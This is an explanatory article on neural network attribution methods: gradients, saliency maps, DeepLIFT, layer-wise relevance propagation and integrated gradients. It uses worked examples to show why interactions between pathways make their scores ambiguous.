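# Attribution methods for neural networks, and why they become unreliable when internal pathways interact

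## What attribution asks, and how a network's parts are connected

Attribution methods explain a neural network's output by dividing responsibility for it among the network's parts. Each part gets a score for how much it contributed. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. Training sets the numbers in that arithmetic, often billions of them, and nobody chooses what each one does. An engineer can therefore inspect every number in a trained network and still not know why it labelled a dog as a wolf.

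Researchers can attribute a network's output to parts of its input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, or to the network's components, which are units inside it that a researcher can change separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) divides the field into input attribution and model component attribution. Researchers can also attribute an output to connections. An edge is a direct connection from one component to another, and a path is a chain of edges from input to output.

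Unlike scores for components, scores for paths can show which route a component's effect takes to the output. Suppose that components A and B both affect the output, and that B takes A's result as one of its inputs. A may affect the output only through B, or it may affect the output directly while B boosts or cancels the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that changing whole components cannot distinguish these two arrangements, and that telling them apart requires an experiment on the separate connections.

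### The transformer as a graph

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use as a standard example, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. Many of these researchers share the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which treats the transformer as a collection of components that add their outputs to a running sum.

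At each token position, the network holds a vector, which in a small model is a list of several hundred numbers. The vector starts as an embedding, a learned code for the token and its position. Each component computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. This running sum is called the residual stream. Researchers say that components "read from" and "write to" the stream, but reading is only multiplying the vector by a matrix, and writing is only adding to the vector.

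An attention head carries information between positions. For position i, it multiplies the stream by one matrix to get a query, and it multiplies the stream at every position j up to and including i by another matrix to get keys. The dot product of query i with key j, divided by a constant, is the attention score s_ij. A function called softmax converts the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

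a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

A third matrix converts the stream at each position j into a value, v_j. The head multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results, and maps the total back into the stream at position i through an output matrix:

head output at i = (Σ_j a_ij v_j) W_O

The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function g to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix, so that MLP(x) = g(x W_in) W_out. The outputs of g are the neurons. A layer normalisation before each attention or MLP block subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. One more normalisation follows the last layer. An unembedding matrix then turns the final vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary,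 and a softmax over the logits gives the probabilities of the possible next tokens.

A transformer can be represented as a graph with its components as nodes. The graph is densely connected because all components add to the same sum, the residual stream, so each one can read what every earlier one wrote, even ten layers back. With the embedding and final output included as nodes, GPT-2 small has 11,611 edges, or 32,491 if a head's queries, keys and values count as separate inputs. An edge means only that one component can influence another. Elhage and colleagues note that a head reads from and writes to a small part of the stream's many dimensions, so two heads can easily share an edge and barely interact.

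### Counting the paths

At each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path goes through one of the 12 attention heads or skips them all, which makes 13 options, and then goes through the MLP or skips it. That gives 26 combinations per layer and 26^12 paths through the network, or about 9.5 × 10^16. Testing them all at a million per second would take about three thousand years. Counting token positions separately would add more paths, because heads can also move information between positions.

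Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) used this counting method in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. They "unravelled" image networks with a residual stream and found 2^n paths through n blocks. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, did the same for attention layers with many heads. By their formula, the attention layers of GPT-2 small alone have 13^12 paths, about 2.3 × 10^13. Only 144 of them pass through exactly one head and 9,504 through exactly two, while nearly nine trillion pass through a head in every layer.

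Many of the paths counted in these figures matter little. In the 110-layer image network that Veit and colleagues trained, paths only 10 to 34 layers deep carried most of the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights. Elhage and colleagues found that in a small two-layer transformer without MLPs, paths through two attention heads in succession made little difference to performance, although they suspected that such paths matter more in larger models. Even if an attribution method scores only the few important paths, adding up their scores can be unreliable when the paths interact.

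### When contributions add

Take a stream that starts at x and passes two blocks, f1 and f2. The result is

y = x + f1(x) + f2(x + f1(x))

If f2 is linear, the last term splits into f2(x) + f2(f1(x)), and y becomes a sum of four terms, one for each path. This split fails if f2 is nonlinear. For example, let x = 1, f1(x) = x, and f2(z) = max(0, z − 1), a neuron that outputs zero until its input exceeds 1. The network's output is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Along the separate paths, f2 receives 1 from x and 1 from f1 and outputs zero for each, so the four contributions add up to only 2. The remaining 1 comes from the two paths through f2 jointly, and arithmetic alone does not determine how to divide it between them.

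Every nonlinear operation in a transformer mixes paths like this. The MLPs do it through g, as in the example. Softmax does it because the weights must sum to 1. If an attention head gives two positions equal scores, each gets a weight of 1/2. Raising one score by 1.1 changes the weights to roughly 3/4 and 1/4, which halves the other position's contribution even though nothing about that position changed. Layer normalisation mixes paths less obviously, since a component that writes a large vector increases the standard deviation by which the network divides every other component's output.

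To make the contributions of the paths add exactly, Elhage and colleagues run a network without MLPs once, record its attention weights, and hold them fixed in a second run. With layer normalisation also set aside, the logits are then a linear function of the tokens. This does not explain the frozen weights, and why a head attended to one word and not another is often the most interesting part. Dong and colleagues expand the output as a sum over paths without freezing anything, but the attention weights in each term still depend on the whole input, so the terms are not independent of one another. Both expansions leave out MLPs, which hold about two thirds of the parameters of a standard transformer.

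Each logit at the end of the network can also be written as an exact sum if the scale of the last layer normalisation is held constant. The final vector is the total of what the embedding, the 144 heads and the 12 MLPs wrote, so the logit is a sum of 157 direct contributions. Ferrando and colleagues present this decomposition as the basis for measuring a component's direct effect. It does not show which earlier components influenced what that component wrote.

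Some questions don't require full linearity. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show that the effects of a component and of everything that bypasses it add if the downstream computation is affine (linear plus a constant) over the relevant range, or if it is the sum of a function of the component and a function of the bypass. If neither condition holds, there can be an interaction, which is the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects.

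### Three test functions

The problem is easiest to see in functions with two inputs. Each of the following goes from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1):

- OR = min(1, x1 + x2)
- AND = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
- SUM = (x1 + x2) / 2

| (x1, x2) | OR | AND | SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For SUM at the input (1, 1), a fair score for x1 is surely 1/2. Resetting x1 to zero lowers the output by 1/2, and switching x1 on from the baseline raises it by 1/2.

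For OR, these two experiments give different results. Resetting x1 changes nothing, because x2 is enough to keep the output at 1, but switching x1 on from the baseline produces the entire output. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network that computes OR to show how methods that perturb one input at a time can miss inputs that matter. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability research will systematically miss causes of this kind, because most of its experiments remove one cause and check whether the effect disappears.

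AND reverses the pattern. Resetting either x1 or x2 removes the whole output, so their scores add up to 2, although the output to be explained is only 1. Switching on x1 alone leaves the output unchanged.

One could instead require that the scores add up to the total change in output, which Shrikumar and colleagues call "summation-to-delta", and that inputs with interchangeable roles get equal scores. Then x1 gets 1/2 in all three functions. The score no longer distinguishes a dispensable input from an indispensable one, though it seems fair. Methods also don't always meet the second requirement in spirit. On min(x1, x2), which matches AND at the four corners, one of the rules that Shrikumar and colleagues examined gives all the credit to the smaller input, which hides the fact that both are relevant.

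The inputs x1 and x2 can equally stand for components inside a network. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that a head that depends on an earlier head can behave like an AND gate, and a pair of redundant heads like an OR gate. (SUM, incidentally, is the average of OR and AND at every input, so a network can compute an additive function out of parts that are not additive at all.)

### A sentence to explain

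For a real network, a researcher has to decide what to explain and what to compare it with. A much-studied example is the indirect object task, in which a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." The right continuation is "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces most of GPT-2 small's behaviour on this task to a circuit of 26 attention heads. A circuit is a subset of components and edges that researchers claim produces a given behaviour.

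The quantity to explain, or metric, is usually the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Anything that raises both logits equally, such as the grammatical expectation that a person comes next, cancels out, so attribution with this metric explains why the model favours Mary over John but not why it favours a name at all. Across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

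That comparison covers only two names, so it slightly overstates the model's performance. The right name had a mean probability of only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task at roughly 80%, presumably because other words sometimes outrank both names.

The sentence above is the clean input, on which the behaviour appears. The experiment compares it with a corrupted input, a matched sentence that removes or changes the behaviour. The choice of corruption determines what the experiment can find, and Heimersheim and Nanda list several options. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the right answer to "John", which reveals components that track who the indirect object is. Replacing it with "Alice" means no name occurs twice, which reveals components that respond to the repetition. Replacing all the names with three unrelated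 ones changes nearly everything relevant to the task. But no corruption can reveal components that treat the clean and corrupted sentences alike, even if the model needs them.

With such a pair, a researcher can perform an ablation, which removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation (the numbers it outputs) with something else. Zero is a poor replacement because later components may rely on the activation's usual level. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used averages over sentences with three unrelated names. Averages over the task's own sentences would have kept what those sentences share, including the repetition of one name, which is part of what the model needs to solve the task. A researcher can also insert the component's activation from a single corrupted input.

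The test functions fit this scheme if 1 stands for a component's clean state and 0 for its corrupted state. Running only the clean and corrupted sentences covers the top and bottom rows of the table, where OR, AND and SUM agree. The functions differ only in the mixed rows, where one component is clean and the other is corrupted, and there may be no ordinary sentence that puts the network in that state.

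## Gradients and saliency maps

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input moves slightly from its current value and the others stay fixed. It requires no corrupted input. For an output y and inputs x1 to xn, the gradient is the list of partial derivatives ∂y/∂x1, ..., ∂y/∂xn. If ∂y/∂x1 is 3, then raising x1 by 0.001 raises y by about 0.003.

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in training, finds all of these numbers at once. The computer runs the network forwards and stores every intermediate value. It then puts a 1 at the output and works backwards, multiplying the number that arrives at each operation by that operation's local derivative. Where a value fed several later operations, it adds up the numbers that come back from them. The number that reaches each input is its partial derivative. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports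 an example on a language model in which the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass took 0.027 seconds.

### A sum over paths

Because backpropagation multiplies along routes and adds where they meet, the gradient equals a sum over all paths from the input to the output:

∂y/∂x = Σ over paths (product of the local derivatives along the path)

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) proves a version of this for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that compute max(0, z). A ReLU's local derivative is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, so one inactive neuron on a path makes that path's term zero. The gradient is therefore the product of the weights along each path, summed over the paths whose neurons are all active.

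The earlier example was y = x + f1(x) + f2(x + f1(x)), with f1(x) = x and f2(z) = max(0, z − 1). At x = 1, all four paths are active and the derivatives along each path multiply to 1, so the gradient is 4. The gradient is exactly the sum of the path terms, although the output could not be split by path in this way. But the terms are still not independent, because f1's contribution keeps the neuron in f2 above its threshold.

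Terms can also cancel. Take y = max(0, 5x) − max(0, 4.9x) at x = 1. The two paths have derivatives of 5 and −4.9, and the gradient is 0.1. Removing the first neuron would lower the output by 5, but nothing in the gradient hints at that, because backpropagation adds the terms together as it goes. (The same cancellation can spoil gradient-based estimates of what a component does.)

### Saliency maps and gradient times input

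Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to explain an image classifier. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image it behaves approximately like a linear function whose weights are the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel, kept the largest of the three colour channels, and displayed the result as a saliency map. The maps could roughly locate objects. In a 2013 localisation contest, the method had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which, unlike Simonyan's network, had trained on object positions.

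Gradient times input gives each input the score x_i · ∂y/∂x_i. The plain gradient describes sensitivity, while this product is meant to describe contribution. For a linear function y = w1x1 + w2x2, the contribution of x1 is w1x1. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, prove that these scores also add up to the output in any ReLU network without biases, the constants that neurons add to their inputs. Scaling such a network's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, and differentiating that identity gives y = Σ x_i · ∂y/∂x_i. In a network with biases, the scores may not add up to the output.

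The product of gradient and input is always zero where the input is zero, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad*. If 0 encodes black, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. The map can also look sharp only because the photograph is sharp, which is one reason some maps barely change when researchers randomise the network's weights.

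Most of these findings come from image classifiers of the 2010s. In a language model, each token enters as a vector, so its gradient is also a vector. A researcher can score the token by the gradient's length or by combining the gradient with the embedding. Liu and colleagues compared these scores on six recent language models and two datasets. They replaced the highest-scoring 5, 10 or 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. Each score did better in six of the twelve comparisons, and with either one the fall was at least three times as large as when random tokens were replaced. The choice between them therefore seems to matter less than one might expect, at least for identifying a group of important tokens.

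### Saturation

At the input (1, 1), the gradients of the three test functions are:

- OR: (0, 0)
- AND: (1, 1)
- SUM: (1/2, 1/2)

Both inputs equal 1, so gradient times input gives the same scores as the gradient alone. The scores add up to 0, 2 and 1 in the three cases, although the output is 1 each time.

For OR, the inputs sum to 2 and the function stops rising at 1. A small change to either input has no effect, so both score zero, even though together they produce the whole output. This is called saturation, where an input has a large overall effect but a tiny derivative at the point of measurement. The gradient here gives the same result as resetting one input at a time, and fails to reveal the same redundancy. At the baseline (0, 0), the results are reversed, with a gradient of (1, 1) for OR and (0, 0) for AND.

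Softmax saturates more gradually. The derivative of an attention weight a with respect to its own score is a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 1/2 and about 0.01 when a is 0.99. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one word therefore passes almost no gradient back through its attention scores, even though those scores determined where the weight went.

### Shattered gradients

Even a nonzero gradient may describe the network's behaviour only very close to the input. Balduzzi and colleagues built untrained networks that take one number and return one number, with 200 ReLUs per layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed like a random walk, so nearby inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, and even neighbouring inputs had almost unrelated gradients.

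The gradient is a sum over active paths, and two different inputs share a smaller fraction of those paths as the network gets deeper. Suppose that each input activates half the neurons in a layer, and that a quarter of the layer is active for both. With N neurons in each of L layers, (N/2)^L paths are active for one input but only (N/4)^L for both. The random weights of different paths are uncorrelated, so only shared paths make the two gradients alike, and the correlation between them is 1/2^L, or about 0.001 at 10 layers.

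Skip connections slow the decay. They carry a layer's input past it and add it to the output, as a residual stream does. A layer cannot switch off a path that skips it, so the two inputs share more paths and the correlation falls as (3/4)^L. The correlation falls only as about 1/(β√L) if the network also uses batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's inputs, and multiplies each layer's contribution by a factor β. For a 100-layer network, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.7 when β is 0.1, and 0.1 when β is 1. They saw the same pattern in untrained image networks on real photographs. The structure of the gradients faded quickly with depth in plain networks but was still visible at 50 layers in networks with skip connections.

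It is less clear how much shattering remains after training. Balduzzi and colleagues expected it to decrease as a network learns, and they did not study transformers, which have skip connections but use layer normalisation. Smilkov and colleagues found some evidence of it in a trained network. When they gradually altered a photograph by an amount too small for a person to see, the derivatives for a single pixel changed a great deal, while the classification stayed correct.

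### Averaging the gradient, or altering it

SmoothGrad, the remedy that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

score(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇y(x + noise), with noise drawn from N(0, σ²)

They recommended a σ of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. The maps looked cleaner than plain gradients in a sample of 200 images, but they evaluated the maps by eye. The averaging needs n backward passes instead of one. The noise also pushes some pixels outside their valid range, and the network's behaviour there adds more noise to the map. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that the share of this added noise was up to about 12.6% in a simple experiment.

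SmoothGrad does little about saturation. For OR at (1, 1), a noisy copy has a nonzero gradient only if its two inputs sum to less than 1. With σ = 0.2, that happens in about two of every ten thousand copies, so each input scores about 0.0002.

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at a ReLU whose input was negative in the forward pass. The deconvolutional network, an older method, blocks it wherever the backward signal is negative. Guided backpropagation blocks the signal in either case, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that, in its variant, a pixel stands out only if every neuron on some path from it is active and every derivative along that path is positive.

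In the example with derivatives of 5 and −4.9, guided backpropagation drops the second path and scores x at 5. This prevents the cancellation by discarding the evidence against the output, and the score is no longer the derivative of anything the network computes. The OR example still gets scores of (0, 0) because no path is active. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced the method and showed cleaner pictures than those from deconvolutional networks. Smilkov and colleagues found its pictures the sharpest of the methods they compared, but they also found that it often failed on images with plain backgrounds and was the worst at separating two objects in the same image, so the sharpness may be misleading.

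### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, replaces each local derivative with a slope over a longer distance. It runs the network on the actual input and on a reference input, such as a blank image. For a neuron whose input moves from z' to z, the Rescale rule uses the multiplier

m = (g(z) − g(z')) / (z − z')

and chains the multipliers backwards as backpropagation chains derivatives. For OR with a reference of (0, 0), the sum of the inputs rises from 0 to 2 and the output from 0 to 1, so m is 1/2 and each input scores 1/2. DeepLIFT therefore escapes saturation, but it gives AND and SUM the same scores as OR.

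Rescale also credits min(x1, x2) entirely to the smaller input. A network can compute this function as x1 − max(0, x1 − x2), where a neuron computes the max term. If x1 = 3 and x2 = 2, x1 scores 3 directly and −3 through the neuron, for a total of 0, while x2 gets credit for the whole output of 2. The RevealCancel rule treats the positive and negative changes to the neuron's input separately and averages their effects over the order in which they are added. Adding the 3 first raises the neuron's output by 3, and adding it after the −2 raises the output by 1, so its average effect is 2. The average effect of the −2 is −1. Because the network subtracts the neuron's output from x1, x1 gets 3 − 2 = 1 and x2 gets 0 − (−1) = 1. *ISeeU* (2019) identifies these averages as Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit.

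The attribution scores depend on the reference input, and Shrikumar and colleagues left open how to choose a good one. The Rescale rule also covers only nonlinearities that turn one number into one number, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains. In attention, by contrast, each weight depends on many attention scores at once and then multiplies a value that can also change.

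### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the output's value as a total amount of "relevance" and divides it backwards, layer by layer, keeping the total constant. Under the common ε-rule, an input i that contributes z_ij = x_i w_ij to neuron j receives a proportional share of that neuron's relevance:

R_i = Σ_j [z_ij / (Σ_k z_kj + ε · sign(Σ_k z_kj))] R_j

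The small constant ε prevents division by numbers close to zero. Gupta and Arora note that in ReLU networks without biases, both this rule and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with a reference of zero reduce to gradient times input.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scores depend on how a function is written. For example, OR can be written as min(1, x1 + x2) or, equivalently, as 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2). At the input (1, 1), the first formula, treated as a single neuron, divides the relevance equally, so x1 and x2 each receive 1/2. The second formula has a hidden neuron that outputs 0 at this input. If constants count as inputs, the constant 1 then receives all the relevance, and x1 and x2 receive none.

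*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the multiplications in attention cause the same trouble. It examines AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers that splits relevance equally between the two factors of a product. For x1x2x3 with inputs 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24. Computed as (x1x2)x3, the scores are 6, 6 and 12. Computed as x1(x2x3), they are 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out, which removes one input and measures the change in the output, gives 24 to each input either way. The paper also tests a small digit classifier trained without softmax in its attention, so that the attention matrices can be multiplied in either order without changing the result. AttnLRP's scores for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79, and neither set correlated much with leave-one-out (0.07 and −0.07).

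Their second argument concerns softmax. AttnLRP passes relevance through it using a linear approximation at the current attention scores, which may say little about what happens when a word disappears. An alternative called CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. You and colleagues compared the two on BERT, a 12-layer language model, which they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews:

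| | Correlation with leave-one-out | Gap between removal orders |
|---|---|---|
| **Single sentences (SST)** | | |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 |
| **Whole reviews (IMDB)** | | |
| AttnLRP | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP clearly agreed better with leave-one-out on single sentences, and bypassing softmax helped most in the middle and late layers. The difference was negligible on whole reviews, so the evidence against the softmax rule comes largely from one dataset and one model.

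The last column comes from a different test, which removes words cumulatively, once starting with the least relevant and once starting with the most relevant. A larger gap between the two results means the scores better separate important words from unimportant ones. Leave-one-out has the smallest gap of the three on both datasets, so it is an odd standard for judging the others. Redundant words could produce this result because, as with OR, removing any one of them changes little unless the others are removed too.

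## Integrated gradients

At the input (1, 1), the gradient of OR is zero because the function stopped rising halfway there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the gradient over the whole way instead. Their method, integrated gradients, follows a straight line from a baseline x' to the actual input x. Like DeepLIFT's reference, the baseline is an input that stands for the absence of whatever the user wants to explain, such as a black image. The score of input i is

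IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂x_i at x' + α(x − x')] dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the distance that input i travels. Take F(x) = min(1, x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The gradient at 2 is zero, but the slope is 1 along the first half of the line, so the average is 1/2. Multiplied by the distance of 2, this gives a score of 1, which is the full change in output.

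A computer approximates the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x'_i) · (1/m) Σ_k [∂F/∂x_i at x' + (k/m)(x − x')], for k = 1 to m

Each point requires a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that they could usually approximate the integral to within 5% with 20 to 300 points, but they used 100 to 1,000 on a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. OR at (1, 1) shows where the error comes from. With 20 points, nine lie below the threshold and the tenth lies exactly on it. If the software sets the slope there to zero, each input scores 0.45 and the total is 0.9 instead of 1. With 300 points, the total is 0.993. A user can detect such errors by comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output.

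### The axioms

A strange-looking attribution may come from a bad method, a badly trained model or an unnatural test image, and Sundararajan and colleagues could think of no experiment that would tell these apart. They therefore began with properties that any attribution method should have, which they called axioms:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score.
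- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.
- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x'). (This is the summation-to-delta of Shrikumar and colleagues.)

The gradient fails sensitivity because it can be zero where the function saturates, even for an input that affected the output. DeepLIFT and LRP fail implementation invariance. LRP, for example, gave different attributions for the two formulas for OR, while integrated gradients gives each input 1/2 under either formula. Integrated gradients also meets completeness. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline x' to x, and the output changes at the rate Σ (x_i − x'_i) ∂F/∂x_i. Integrating that rate over α gives the total change, F(x) − F(x').

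The original proof assumed only that F is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, showed that this is not enough. They instead required F to have bounded steepness and to be differentiable at almost every point on the line from the baseline to the input, a condition that common networks can meet. The function max(x1, x2), which matches OR at the four corners, violates this condition because its partial derivatives do not exist anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Software still returns attributions for it, but they can depend on how the function is written. If a programmer writes it as max(0, x1 − x2) + x2 and the software sets the ReLU's slope at zero to 0, x2 gets all the credit, whereas swapping x1 and x2 in the formula gives all the credit to x1. The function is the same either way, so even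 implementation invariance fails in practice.

### What the axioms single out

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their axioms lead almost uniquely to this method, but their argument relies on two claims that are false as stated. They added two axioms, linearity (the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores) and "dummy" (an input that the function ignores scores zero). They first claimed that only path methods, which integrate the gradient along some path from the baseline to the input, satisfy all the axioms. They then claimed that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values.

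The claim about path methods came from economics. In a cost-sharing problem, F is the cost of a project as a function of what each participant demands, and the scores are the participants' bills. Integrated gradients is the same calculation as the Aumann-Shapley rule of 1974. Under that rule, all demands grow from zero in proportion, and each participant pays the marginal cost of their own demand along the way. More demand never lowers the cost, so economists could assume that no bill is negative. A network's output, however, can fall as an input rises. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the theorem therefore does not hold for networks, because paths that double back also meet the axioms.

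They repaired it by adding an axiom that no score may be negative if the output never falls as the inputs move steadily from baseline to input. This rules out paths that double back, but it still allows all other paths and any average over them. One such average is the Shapley value, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over all possible orders.

The claim about the straight line fails because the symmetry axiom applies only where interchangeable inputs have equal values. Lerma and Lucas constructed paths that are straight when those values are equal and curved otherwise. They called the example artificial and saw no reason to use it. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) makes a similar argument for a practical method. The method's path adapts to the network and preserves symmetry as long as interchangeable inputs stay equal along it.

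Stronger axioms do single out integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove that among single paths that do not double back, only the straight line both preserves symmetry and gives the same scores when an input's units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Another of their results depends on how credit for a product is divided among its inputs. For x1^100 · x2, with both inputs at 2 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives x1 a share of 100/101 because x1 appears 100 times in the product, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that one method is best for every purpose.

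Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree even on a simple function. Take min(x1, x2) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The Shapley value assigns 1/2 to each variable. Integrated gradients assigns everything to x1, because x1 is the smaller of the two all along the line from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective, but Shrikumar and colleagues criticised the integrated gradients result for hiding a relevant input. That result is also unstable, since all the credit moves from x1 to x2 when the input changes from (1, 1.01) to (1.01, 1).

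### Identical scores for OR, AND and SUM

The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points (t, t). Along it, OR equals min(1, 2t), AND equals max(0, 2t − 1), and SUM equals t. Their gradients are:

| | t below 1/2 | t above 1/2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| AND | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| SUM | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |

Each input travels a distance of 1, so the averages are the scores. They add up to 1 every time, which the gradient at (1, 1) managed only for SUM. But, as with any method that satisfies completeness and symmetry, they cannot show whether the two inputs are redundant, jointly necessary or independent, and a more accurate integral would not help. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not addressed interactions between inputs. (Integrated Hessians, a later extension, uses second derivatives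 to score pairs.)

Inspecting the gradients before averaging them does not solve the problem either. Consider the function

G = [min(1, 2·x1) + min(1, 2·x2)] / 2

G is a sum of separate functions of x1 and x2, so the inputs do not interact. On the line, however, G has the same values as OR, and the same gradients wherever the gradients exist. The two functions differ away from the line. At (1, 0), for example, OR is 1 and G is 1/2.

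This limits what we can conclude from methods that reweight the gradients along the line. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, average the scores over baselines drawn from the line, and prove that this gives the later gradients more weight. With uniform sampling, each input scores 1/8 for OR, 3/8 for AND and 1/4 for SUM. The three functions get different scores, but G gets 1/8, the same as OR, so the scores reflect where on the line the output rises, not whether the inputs interact. They also no longer add up to the change in output from the original baseline.

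Kamalov and colleagues designed the method to suppress noise, and under a simple model of random gradient noise it cuts the variance of the scores to a third. For a linear function such as SUM, though, it also halves the scores, so the variance relative to the squared score rises by a third.

A path that raises x1 to 1 first and then x2 does separate the functions, because it passes through the point (1, 0). OR then gets the scores (1, 0), AND gets (0, 1), and SUM and G both get (1/2, 1/2). But the order is arbitrary, and it determines which of two interchangeable inputs gets the credit. Averaging over both orders removes the arbitrariness but returns every score to 1/2.

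### What counts as absence

For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a black image as the baseline, since a classifier's score for most labels is close to zero on it. A low score alone is not enough, because an imperceptibly altered photograph of a microscope could also score zero for "elephant", and attributions relative to that picture would partly reflect the microscope.

With a black baseline, black pixels always score zero, as they do with gradient times input, even when black is part of what the network recognises. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a picture of a blackbird. Some researchers average the scores over a black and a white baseline, or over many training images used as baselines. This makes the result depend less on any one baseline, but it also mixes several comparisons into one number.

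For text, Sundararajan and colleagues used all-zero embeddings as the baseline. No word has this embedding, but they reasoned that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so a zero embedding would represent a completely unimportant word. This reasoning seems weaker for transformers, where layer normalisation largely removes differences in norm before each block uses the vectors.

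Integrated gradients has had uneven results on recent language models. Liu and colleagues tested it with 20 points in their token-removal experiments. On Gemma-3 1B, removing the tokens it ranked highest lowered the log-probability of the correct word by an average of 0.69 on English passages, compared with 1.56 for gradient times input. It also did clearly worse than gradient times input on LLaMA-3.2 3B. Across the twelve combinations of model and dataset, it beat gradient times input by more than 0.01 only once, on translation with Gemma-3 4B, where it did better than every other method tested.

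Layer normalisation may explain some of this. After normalisation, an embedding and half that embedding are nearly the same vector, so much of the change along the line can happen very close to zero, where 20 evenly spaced points may miss it. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suspect that a model's architecture affects which attribution method works best, and point to Gemma-3's mixture of local and global attention.

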